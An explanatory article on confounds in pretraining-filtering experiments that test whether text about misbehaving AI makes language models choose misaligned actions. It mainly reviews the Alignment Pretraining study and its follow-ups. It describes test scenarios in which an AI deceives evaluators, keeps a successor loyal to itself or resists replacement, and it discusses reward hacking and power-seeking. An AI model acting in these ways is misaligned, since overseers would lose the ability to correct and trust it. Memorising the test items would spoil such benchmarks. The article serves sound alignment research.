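# Confounds in pretraining filtering experiments that test where language model dispositions come from

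## What is a filtering ablation, and what is it meant to show?

A filtering ablation is an experiment that tests what a language model learned from one category of its training text. Researchers train one model on a full collection of text (a corpus) and a second on the same corpus without that category, then compare the two. If the second model behaves differently, the obvious conclusion is that the removed text caused the difference.

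Researchers have recently used filtering ablations to study where a model's dispositions come from. For example, they might test whether a model chooses deception in a test scenario because its training text contained many stories about deceptive machines. The answer matters in practice because developers can filter their training data too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, ranks the curation and filtering of training data as the safeguard hardest to remove from a model once its weights are public. But the obvious conclusion from a filtering experiment can be wrong, because real filters remove some documents they should keep and miss some they should remove. Even a perfect filter would leave more than one explanation for a changed score.

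### The stages of training

A language model learns by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its internal weights after each batch to improve its predictions. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a "base model". It has broad knowledge, but developers have not yet adapted it to a particular use. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so researchers who want to know how it would act as an assistant have to give it that role in the prompt, for instance by opening with "You are an AI assistant".

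Midtraining follows pretraining. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe it as a stage in which developers switch to better data, change the schedule of the learning rate (which sets how far each batch moves the weights) and extend the length of text the model can handle. The term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want.

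The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for every stage of its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to extend it to long documents. The developers also deliberately included instruction data in midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. If a filtering ablation filters only the pretraining corpus, the model may still be trained on the filtered-out kind of text in later stages.

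### Dispositions and capabilities

A capability is what a model can do when it tries, while a disposition is what it tends to do when it could take any of several actions. Much of the literature calls dispositions "propensities". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents tests for 28 propensities, makes the same distinction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. The system finds the best allocation when those factors are absent and a worse one when they are present, so its failure comes from the bias rather than a lack of ability.

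In the model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, capabilities and dispositions also affect success on a task differently. More of a capability always raises the chance of success, but too much or too little of a disposition such as risk aversion lowers it, because a reckless system takes terrible bets and a timid one turns down good ones. They argue that many existing tests confuse capability with disposition when the scenarios vary in difficulty. A model that can't follow a hard scenario still picks an answer, and the test counts that answer as evidence of a disposition.

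Ablations on dispositions often measure a misalignment rate. "Misalignment" usually means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Researchers write scenarios that each offer one aligned action and one misaligned action, then count the share in which the model picks the misaligned one. A model that guesses at random would score about 50 percent.

### Why removal looks like a clean test

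Nobody can tell from inspecting a finished model which of its training documents produced a given tendency. Influence functions, a prominent statistical shortcut, estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training document were absent, without retraining the model. But they rest on assumptions that neural networks usually violate. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a filtering ablation as the standard for checking these estimates.

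Their experiment is one of the cleanest versions of this design. They chose grammatical rules, such as the agreement between "boy" and "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". They parsed a corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed the sentences that showed the pattern, and trained small models on the full and filtered corpora. If the model trained on the full corpus gives "The boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "The boy hurt herself", and the model trained on the filtered corpus does not, they infer that the first model learned the rule from the removed sentences.

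Sindlinger and colleagues set two conditions: the filter must be able to tell the target text from the rest, and the property must come from specific examples rather than emerge from many unrelated ones together. They admit that this is an idealisation. It is plausible for reflexive pronouns, because the language has only a handful of them. It seems unsafe to assume either condition for stories about treacherous machines, because no word list covers them all and a model could learn about treachery from many other sources.

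### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Researchers have most wanted to test the effect of text about misbehaving AI. Alex Turner (2025), a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that pretraining a powerful model to predict blog posts about the bad goals of powerful models makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) later tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by removing text about AI from a pretraining corpus. They describe the mechanism in terms of roles. A base model learns from its corpus what to expect of many kinds of character. When a prompt casts it as an AI assistant, it draws on the corpus's text about AIs, and if that text mostly showed them lying and grabbing power, the model becomes more likely to produce the same behavior.

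The claim is about a model's dispositions, but it is easily mistaken for one about its knowledge. Readers of the essay objected that a capable model would rediscover deception even if developers removed every mention of it from the training data. Turner replied that a model could fully know that deception exists without affecting his point. He wanted to know whether training on many statements that AIs deceive makes a model more likely to deceive.

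The hypothesis remains in dispute. Turner called it "pretty hypothetical" in an interview for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project expects post-training to increasingly shape an AI's values, and imitation of characters from pretraining text to matter less. It bases this on the growing share of computing power that goes into post-training. The group concedes that it knows of no formal argument linking a stage's share of compute to its share of influence on values, so the prediction is an informed guess. It also concerns future models, and leaves open how pretraining text affects current ones.

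### The comparison researchers want and the one they get

Write C for the full corpus and T for the target text, the documents whose effect is in question. Let Y be the behaviour score of a model after training on a given corpus. Y varies from run to run even when the corpus stays the same, because a model starts from random weights and the documents arrive in random order. The quantity of interest is therefore the average over many runs, written E. The wanted comparison is

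E[Y(C)] − E[Y(C ∖ T)]

where C ∖ T means the corpus without the target text. If Y is a misalignment rate, a positive value means that the target text raised it. Removal tests whether the text was needed for the behaviour, given everything else in the corpus. It does not test whether the text would be enough to produce the behaviour alone.

Nobody has a complete list of T, so nobody can remove exactly T. A filter flags a set of documents F, and the team removes that set and usually adds replacement text R, so that both models train on the same amount. The experiment then delivers

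E[Y(C)] − E[Y((C ∖ F) + R)]

Three groups of documents separate the second formula from the first:

- surviving documents, which belong to T but not to F, and which stay in the corpus
- wrongly removed documents, which belong to F but not to T
- the replacement text R.

An empty R does not solve the problem, because the second model then trains on less text, and that can change a model too.

The filter's recall is the share of T that it catches, and its precision is the share of F that is target text. Raising one tends to lower the other. For example, a longer blocklist (a list of words that mark a document for removal) catches more stories about rogue AI but also more reviews of robot vacuum cleaners.

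The remaining error of execution is chance variation between runs. The formulas use averages over many runs, but a team may be able to afford only one of each kind. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million. Tice and colleagues spent about 20,000 GPU-hours on each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models and could not afford repeats. Giving both models the same starting weights, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, removes some of this variation, but their models were still trained on documents in different orders.

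### An invented example

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are target documents about misbehaving AI. A blocklist flags 15,000 documents, including 8,000 target documents, so its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 53 percent. Removing the flagged documents leaves 2,000 target documents in the corpus and discards 7,000 harmless ones. The team refills the corpus by drawing 15,000 documents at random from the 985,000 it kept, which adds about 30 extra copies of the surviving target documents. It then trains one model on the original corpus and one on the filtered corpus. The full model has a misalignment rate of 40 percent and the filtered model 36 percent.

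The drop from 40 to 36 percent doesn't show how much the target text affected the rate. Removing all of it might have lowered the rate to 30 percent, with the 2,000 surviving documents keeping it at 36, since a fifth of the documents may carry more than a fifth of the effect. It is also possible that the target text had no effect. The 7,000 wrongly removed documents might have included news reports about fraud at automated trading firms, and losing those reports could have caused the whole four-point drop.

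The difference may also be due to chance rather than the data. If the rate varies between runs on an identical corpus with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points (3 times the square root of 2). If that variation is roughly normal, a gap of four points or more in either direction will occur by chance about a third of the time.

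All three explanations produce the same pair of numbers, 40 and 36, but the errors differ in how they distort the result. Target documents that the filter misses make a real effect look smaller, as long as they affect the model the way the rest of the target text does, and they cannot create a false effect. Wrongly removed documents, replacement text and chance can each hide a real effect, inflate it or produce a false one.

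### What a perfect filter would leave open

Suppose the filter flags exactly T, the replacement text is inert, and the team can afford a hundred runs of each kind. The team then has the comparison it wanted, but it could still be wrong to interpret that comparison as proof of where a disposition came from.

Filtering may remove text that the model needs to understand the test. Documents about misbehaving AI also discuss shutdown, oversight and successor models. A model trained without them may understand the scenarios less well and guess more often, which in a two-option test moves its rate of choosing either option towards 50 percent. Guessing would raise a rate of 40 percent and lower a rate of 60 percent, but neither change would show what the model tends to do in situations it understands. A change in capability can therefore be mistaken for a change in disposition, or hide one.

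Text left in the corpus can also teach the same lesson as the text removed. Turner's essay cites an influence function analysis of a model's answer that it would prefer to remain functional. The most influential training text was a script about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that resists its own shutdown. Bronson Schoen, commenting under the essay, pointed to the second most influential text, a passage about a man nearly dead of thirst who encounters a snake. Schoen took it as a sign that the model had a grasp of self-preservation without any fiction about AI. If he is right, removing the HAL script would barely change the misalignment rate, because text like the snake passage would remain. A researcher who concluded that such scripts have no influence would be mistaken if the HAL script had influenced the model trained on the full corpus.

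The test prompt can reintroduce the kind of content that the filter removed. A typical prompt tells the model that it is an AI, that its developers plan to replace it, and that it could quietly act to prevent this. The prompt sets up a story about a misbehaving AI and leaves the model to finish it. Both the filtered and unfiltered models read it just before they answer, so a difference that pretraining created between them may shrink or disappear in their scores.

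## What happened when text about AI was removed from pretraining?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., January 2026, revised February 2026) is the most direct test so far of the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis. Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch on corpora that differed in their text about AI, then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. A model trained on almost no text about AI chose the misaligned action less often than one trained on an ordinary corpus. Adding text about well-behaved AI to the ordinary corpus lowered the rate much more than filtering did.

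### The four models

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The team pretrained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a public corpus of web text, and followed this with 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The midtraining mix included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the test. The models differ in what the team removed or added at both stages:

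- The Unfiltered model trained on the ordinary corpus, with whatever text about AI it happened to contain.
- The Filtered model trained on the same corpus after a blocklist had removed most of the documents about AI.
- The Misalignment Upsampled model trained on the ordinary corpus plus invented documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action. (To upsample a kind of text is to raise its share of the corpus.)
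- The Alignment Upsampled model trained on the ordinary corpus plus invented documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well.

The blocklist flagged any document that contained a general AI term such as "large language model", or that mentioned an intelligent machine along with a negative word such as "dangerous". It flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data. The team replaced the flagged documents with random repeats of documents it had kept. The Filtered and Unfiltered models therefore both trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, but only 453.5 billion of the Filtered model's tokens were distinct.

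The hypothesis concerns text about AIs that misbehave, but the blocklist also removes neutral and favourable text about AI. This broad filter suited the team, which wanted a blank background for its experiments with added text as well as a test of natural text. But it means that the comparison between the Filtered and Unfiltered models measures the effect of all text about AI, rather than of stories about rogue machines alone.

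For the two upsampled models, the team had other language models write about 15 million documents, including news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots. Each upsampled model got about 5 billion tokens of these documents in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, or roughly 1 percent of its training text.

### The questions

The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is an AI designing its successor. The AI has found some techniques that could make the successor adopt the developers' goals and others that could make it loyal to the AI's own values. The aligned option is to use the techniques that favor the developers' goals, even though the AI's preferences may not survive. The misaligned option is to use the techniques that favor the AI's values and make the successor look aligned to its evaluators.

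Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the questions from real documents about AI safety. The Articles set has 2,671 questions based on blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. The Textbook set has 1,503 questions based on ten chapters of a textbook. The team made invented documents to match the Articles questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question. It made none for the Textbook questions, so the Textbook set tests whether the effect of the added documents carries over to situations they did not cover. The Filtered and Unfiltered models never trained on invented documents, so for them the two sets are just two samples of similar questions.

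Small models are sensitive to the wording of a question and the order of its options, so the team asked every question in eight formats (four wordings, each with the options in both orders) and averaged the results. It also checked the answer key with GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1 percent of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. The labels are therefore clear to a strong model, though a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not follow the scenarios nearly as well.

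### Misalignment rates before post-training

The table gives the misalignment rates, in percent, that Tice and colleagues report. The last two columns are for the Articles questions after post-training. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, and the "HHH" prompt describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Model | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, HHH prompt |
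|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Misalignment Upsampled | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Alignment Upsampled | 9.2 | about 6 | 13.2 | 9.3 |

In the base models, filtering lowered the misalignment rate by 13.8 points on the Articles questions and by 17.9 points on the Textbook questions. Adding text about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to the Textbook questions.

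The result for the Misalignment Upsampled model is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If text about misbehaving AI raises the misalignment rate, billions of extra tokens of it should raise the rate further. The rate did rise by 6 points on the Articles questions, but it barely changed on the Textbook questions, going from 39.6 to 40.1 percent, even though removing the natural text about AI had lowered it there by almost 18 points. The Textbook rate could have gone higher, because similar documents pushed it well above 40 percent when the team added them only near the end of training. The team says it lacks clear explanations for several of its results about timing. One possibility is that the invented documents were too narrow to affect questions they weren't written for, at least when spread thinly over all of training. Another is that filtering lowered the rate by removing something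 other than depictions of misbehaving AI.

### Misalignment rates after post-training

The team then post-trained all four models on the same data, 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This shrank the gap between the Unfiltered and Filtered models on the Articles questions from about 14 points to between 4 and 6. Without a system prompt, the Unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34.9 percent of the time and the Filtered model 30.8 percent. With the HHH prompt, the rates were 33.5 and 27.7 percent.

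The gap between the Unfiltered and Filtered models depends on the system prompt. When the prompt was just "You are an AI assistant", the Unfiltered model's rate rose from 34.9 to 41.0 percent, while the Filtered model's rose only from 30.8 to 31.4 percent. On the Textbook questions, the prompt added 9.6 points to the Unfiltered model's rate and 1.1 to the Filtered model's. This is what one would expect if the words "AI assistant" lead a model to draw on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, since the Filtered model had much less to draw on.

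In some ways this is better evidence for the hypothesis than the headline gap. It compares each model with itself under different prompts, so anything that shifts a model's rate equally under every prompt cancels out. But the comparison still includes only one model of each kind, and models may also vary by chance in how strongly they react to a system prompt.

Post-training also produced a result in the opposite direction. Without a system prompt, the post-trained Misalignment Upsampled model had a rate of 26.9 percent, 8 points below the Unfiltered model and also below the Filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. If so, text about misbehaving AI can make a base model worse but the finished assistant better, and the result of a filtering ablation will depend on whether researchers test the model before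 or after post-training. Alternatively, chance differences between training runs could produce an 8-point gap, in which case the 4-point effect of filtering could easily be due to chance too.

### Filtering a corpus that already has good examples

The team also added its documents about well-behaved AI to the filtered corpus, which shows the effect of filtering when those documents are present. In the base models, filtering lowered the misalignment rate on the Articles questions from 9.2 to 4.2 percent. No consistent benefit remained after post-training. Without a system prompt, the rate was 13.2 percent with the unfiltered corpus and 15.6 percent with the filtered one. With the HHH prompt, the rates were 9.3 and 7.3 percent, respectively.

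Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison with models that received the good examples only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it. Filtering helped the post-trained models by a few points in some cases and hurt by about 3 points in another. They concluded that the gains from filtering did not justify the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful training data.

A rate of 9 percent leaves little room for improvement, so an effect that would be visible at 40 percent could go undetected in these models. But after post-training, some differences were positive and others negative, which suggests that any remaining effect of filtering was no larger than the noise.

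### How the researchers interpret the result

Tice and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that exposure to natural text about AI causes a model to choose misaligned actions more often, and that text about good behaviour causes it to choose them less often. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model brings to a role.

However, they recommend adding text rather than removing it, and they suggest why filtering did less. Many of their documents about well-behaved AI show the AI considering a misaligned action and then rejecting it. The Filtered model was trained on almost no text about AIs in high-stakes situations, so it probably hasn't learned why such an action would be harmful. On this account, it chooses fewer misaligned actions because it has fewer expectations about AI, and it hasn't learned to prefer the alternative.

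The paper lists several limitations of the study. The test questions are short and offer two options, whereas a realistic test would need long tasks and tool use, which models of this size can't manage. The post-training left out reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concern users who ask for harmful things, while the test is about AIs that deceive or seek power. The models are small and trained only on English text.

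The team trained each model only once. It defends this by citing other research that found training surprisingly stable from run to run, and by pointing to its use of several prompt wordings and of results from different points during midtraining. The different wordings and midtraining results cannot replace a second run. Different wordings show how much the score depends on the question format, and measurements during midtraining follow the same model as it changes. A model that happened to come out unusually misaligned could look that way in every wording and at every measurement.

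### What readers of the first draft objected to

The team posted an early draft online and asked for comments. For that draft, the team had added the documents about well-behaved AI to the filtered corpus. The misalignment rate fell from 41 percent in the unfiltered model to 4 percent, but this drop combined the effects of the filtering and the added documents, and several readers asked for a model with the added documents and no filter. The team trained one, found that it did about as well, and made it the main Alignment Upsampled model in the paper.

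One reader expected filtering to make models more aligned at first but to cause other kinds of misalignment later. The filter removes most of the text from which a model could learn whether an AI's action is good or bad. For example, a model that has never read about reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted, may try it less often. But if the model discovers it by chance and training rewards it, the model has no context for what it did and may draw worse lessons about how to behave in general.

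The team, which ran the best-known ablation of this kind, replied that it did not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. It worried mainly that a filtered model would reason badly about AI and so be less useful for safety research and for advising policymakers and the public on the risks. So the team treats filtering mostly as a way to study models and doesn't propose it as a safeguard.

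Another reader worried that filtering could remove a warning sign. When something goes wrong in training, today's models seem to have a strong tendency to behave in openly malicious ways, which makes the problem easy to spot. A filtered model might develop a narrower fault that nobody notices. This is speculation, but if it's right, a lower misalignment rate isn't always an improvement.

Another objection was that the real danger comes from capable agents that seek power because it helps with almost any goal, whether or not they have read about it. The team's reply, which is relevant to every filtering ablation, was that nobody can yet easily tell whether a model seeks power for that reason or because it is imitating characters from its training text. If a model still sought power after researchers removed the text about such characters, the case for the first explanation would be much stronger.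 The experiment is sensible, but the model could also keep seeking power because of documents the filter missed or similar stories about people.

Some readers also suspected that the added documents worked so well because they closely resembled the test questions. That objection applies to the upsampled models but not to the comparison between the Filtered and Unfiltered models.

### Other differences between the Filtered and Unfiltered models

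The paper's error bars show how much the misalignment rate varied across the eight prompt formats, but not how much it would vary if the team trained the same two models again. So although the base models' error bars are only 1 or 2 points, they don't tell us whether the 13.8-point gap would persist after retraining.

For the base-model gap of 13.8 points to be at least twice the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, the standard deviation of the rate across runs would have to be below about 4.9 points. That seems plausible, though nobody has measured it for these models. For the 4.1-point gap after post-training to meet the same threshold, the standard deviation would have to be below about 1.5 points, which is much more demanding. The team estimates that each model cost about $35,000 to train, so a second pair would cost about $70,000.

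The two models also have different origins. For the Unfiltered model, the team took a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) from Deep Ignorance, a filtering study that O'Brien and colleagues published in 2025, and gave it new midtraining. The team says its own pretraining closely followed that study's settings, so there may be no important difference. But if there was one, for example in the order of the documents, it would affect the comparison between the Unfiltered model and every model the team pretrained itself.

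The Unfiltered model may be unusual, because it had the strongest tendency of all the models to favour an option for its position, both before and after post-training. The team averaged over both orders, but position bias still pulls the misalignment rate towards 50 percent, just as guessing does.

Position bias probably has a small effect here and could explain only a small part of the base-model gap. If the Unfiltered model picked the first option regardless of content on a fifth of the questions, it would pick that option 60 percent of the time overall, which is the top of the range where most of the team's prompts fell. Its misalignment rate on the remaining questions would then be 43.4 percent instead of 44.7. Even if it picked the first option 70 percent of the time, the correction would be only 3.5 points.

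Only one pair of models avoids the reused checkpoint. The team pretrained both models with added text about well-behaved AI throughout, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered corpus. Filtering made little difference in this pair, with a 5-point drop in the base model and no consistent effect after post-training. The added text had already brought the rates so low, however, that this result doesn't show that the reused checkpoint caused the larger gap elsewhere. Still, the evidence for a large filtering effect comes from one comparison with one baseline.

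Finally, the team filtered the data for both pretraining and midtraining. The gap could have arisen mostly during midtraining, the last 50 billion tokens, when the models trained on better data and on multiple-choice questions. To find out, the team would have to filter only one of the two stages.

### Later experiments on the same question

ICML, a machine-learning conference, has since listed the paper by Tice and colleagues, but no published study appears to have repeated its filtering comparison. Most follow-up work has instead tested the effect of adding text.

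In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another trained on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had post-training for reasoning but no safety training. On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps.

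The models did not rank in the same order on more realistic tests. The two models with extra documents scored about the same on most of the chat tests, and both matched or beat the model that had skipped the stage. On tests where the models carried out tasks, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may help by making the subject more salient to the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. If that's right, a filter that removes text about misbehaving AI could remove useful training data. The results also raise the possibility that the two-option questions measure something that doesn't carry over to realistic behaviour, but OpenAI's experiment differed from the original in too many ways to settle this.

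In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily later training overrides a disposition of this kind. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented shipping business, in which dispatchers either follow a charter or maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on examples where both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives led to different choices, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they changed 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 percent. The gap that Tice and colleagues found after post-training may therefore depend heavily on their choice of post-training data, which had little to do with the behaviour they tested.

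*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a second filtering test. The researchers mainly studied adding short reflections by a well-behaved assistant to the pretraining corpus, but they also trained a 3-billion-parameter model without harmful text. A classifier flagged harmful documents, which made up 5.5 percent of the 500 billion tokens. Instead of replacing them, the researchers left them in place and excluded them from the calculation that updates the model's weights. The filtered and ordinary models therefore went through the same documents in the same order, which avoids the repeated text in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

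Minder and colleagues tested their models on two-option moral dilemmas for AIs, some with a risky option such as deception. Models trained on the assistant's reflections from the start made fewer risky choices, but those trained without any reflections, including the filtered model, showed no such improvement. This result doesn't conflict with that of Tice and colleagues, who filtered out text about AI rather than harmful text of every kind. But if removing harmful text in general does little, the lower misalignment rate in *Alignment Pretraining* is less likely to be a side effect of having less harmful text in the corpus.

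## How much of the target text survives a filter?

Nobody knows how many documents about misbehaving AI remained in the corpus that Tice and colleagues filtered. They report that their blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data, but that figure does not measure how much the filter missed. A filter's miss rate is the share of target documents it misses, or 1 minus its recall. In a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, a miss rate of 1 percent can leave thousands of target documents in place. The miss rate is hard to measure because researchers have to find the documents that their own filter missed.

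### How a blocklist misses documents

The blocklist in that experiment has 685 terms. Any one of 221 specific terms, such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet" (the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films), is enough to flag a document. The rest flag a document only when one of 128 terms for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", appears with one of 336 words that suggest trouble, such as "manipulates" or "extinction".

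A document that meets neither condition stays in the corpus, whatever it is about. A story might pass because it refers to its computer only by an invented name. A model could also learn the same lesson from a fable with no machines, about a clay servant who turns on his maker. The filter's terms are English, so a Japanese story about a treacherous robot would probably pass too. That matters little for Tice and colleagues, who used an English corpus, but more for developers who train on many languages.

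Some filters also require more than one match. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) keeps any document with fewer than two listed terms, without further review. This spares harmless documents that happen to use one technical word, but it may also let through short target documents that use only one.

Blocklists are better at finding a passing remark in a long page because a match counts wherever it occurs. For example, Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged a podcast transcript in which the host mostly advertises a free networking course. The relevant part is a remark near the end that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species.

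### How a classifier misses documents

A classifier scores each document by how likely it is to belong to the target category. Developers train it on labelled examples, choose a threshold, and remove every document that scores above that threshold. A classifier can catch a paraphrase that contains no listed term. But it is reliable only on documents that resemble its examples, so a classifier trained on essays about AI risk might give a low score to a screenplay on the same subject.

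Filters are especially likely to miss passing remarks. A long novel with one paragraph about an AI deceiving its makers may score low because most of the novel is about something else. O'Brien and colleagues score long documents in chunks and flag the whole document if any chunk passes the threshold. This helps, but a remark that is brief even within its chunk can still be missed. *DETER* (2026), a study of keeping medical knowledge out of language models, points out that a filter for whole documents leaves medical passages inside the documents it keeps.

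Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall but reduces precision. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filters individual tokens, found that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if developers set the threshold for very high recall.

To save computation, some filters run a blocklist first and send only the matches to a classifier. The classifier can restore documents that the blocklist flagged wrongly, but it can't remove target documents that the blocklist missed.

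### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful published account of how to choose a classifier and a threshold. It describes an attempt to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The target was knowledge rather than a disposition, but the results show that a classifier can do very well in testing and then fail on a real corpus.

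The team compared several kinds of classifier. The one that used the most compute was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counts as harmful. Another was a much smaller language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples. The one that used the least compute looked for the names of hazardous items. The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so it had language models write some by answering harmless and harmful science questions.

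The team ranked the classifiers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The prompted Sonnet classifier scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned one 0.94. We can't work out the miss rate from these scores alone. At an F1 of 0.94, a classifier that flags no harmless documents misses 11 percent of the harmful ones, while one that flags some harmless documents might miss none.

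Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier and also tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The second step did not help, even though Sonnet had ranked first. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used for testing, and suggest that written instructions may not capture the line between harmful and harmless text as well as labelled examples do.

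The small classifier worked best alone. Filtering with it at a threshold of 0.939 lowered the model's accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points, which is the 33 percent reduction the team reports. The team found no significant loss in useful capabilities at this threshold. When it filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

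Two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing therefore remained. Some of it may come from documents that the filter missed, and some may come from ordinary science text, which the team wanted to keep. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The team checked the filter's precision by reading samples of the flagged documents, and found that they matched the category it wanted to remove. To check recall, the team would have had to read documents that the filter had kept.

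### Why a disposition is harder to label than a topic

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also filter out text that describes or encourages scheming, deception and sabotage by AIs. It would be harder to agree on labels for this text than for weapons research, because a writer can describe a disposition in almost any words. Weapons research has a technical vocabulary, and an expert can usually tell whether a page contains it.

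For example, labellers would have to decide whether a robot that lies to protect a child is misaligned. They would also need a rule for essays that describe an AI takeover in order to argue that it is unlikely. Reasonable people will disagree about these cases, so a classifier trained on one person's labels will miss documents that another person would include.

Tice and colleagues defined the target text broadly, grouping text about misaligned AI with stories about any intelligent non-human entity in conflict with humans. With a narrower definition, the same blocklist could have a different recall on the same corpus. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the definition and some examples of borderline cases.

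### The test on 230 documents

Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents to develop their blocklist, and 230 of these belonged to this broad misalignment category. They designed the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10 percent of the training data.

Catching 230 out of 230 would be strong evidence if the documents were a fresh random sample of the target text. If the true miss rate is m, the chance that the filter catches all 230 is

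(1 − m)^230

which falls to 5 percent when m is about 1.3 percent. Researchers could then say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1.3 percent. A common shortcut gives the same answer: when a test finds no misses, divide 3 by the number of documents (3/230 = 0.013).

This bound doesn't apply to the blocklist, because the team built the list to catch the same 230 documents it was tested on. A list made of one unusual phrase from each document would also catch all 230 and flag far less than 10 percent of the corpus, but it would miss nearly all other target text. The real list is much more general and probably catches most of the target text, but we can't tell how much it misses from a perfect score on the documents used to design it. The appendix that describes the filter gives no recall figure for fresh documents.

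*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Classical Chinese language model with a knowledge cutoff, acknowledges the same problem with one of its own checks. The check looked for the markers of modern text that the cleaning rules had used, so a good result showed only that the rules had run and could not establish that the corpus was clean.

The sources of the 230 documents also favour a blocklist. The team took most of its labelled documents from web pages containing science-fiction terms, from LessWrong (a forum with much discussion of AI risk) and from a collection of AI safety literature. A story with no such terms was unlikely to enter the test, so even a fresh sample from the same sources would probably overestimate the blocklist's recall.

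O'Brien and colleagues report a recall of about 98 percent for their own blocklist, but the blocklist had already flagged all the web documents in their test. Tice and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review some documents, but only flagged ones. Neither check could find a web document that the blocklist had missed.

### From a miss rate to a number of documents

The number of survivors is simple to calculate if we know three quantities:

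surviving documents = corpus size × target share × miss rate

If a corpus has 500 million documents, 0.1 percent of them are target text, and a filter misses 1.3 percent of those target documents, then 6,500 target documents survive (500,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.013).

The corpus size is realistic, since O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus had about 410 million documents. The other two figures are assumptions. The 1.3 percent miss rate is the upper bound from an ideal test that nobody has run on this blocklist, so the true rate could be lower or much higher. If the filter missed 10 percent of the target documents, 50,000 would survive.

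If the filter removes about 9 percent of the corpus, as the blocklist did, 6,500 surviving target documents are roughly 1 in 70,000 of the documents that remain. Documents this rare are very hard to count. Whether so few can affect a model's behaviour is a separate question.

### How to count the survivors

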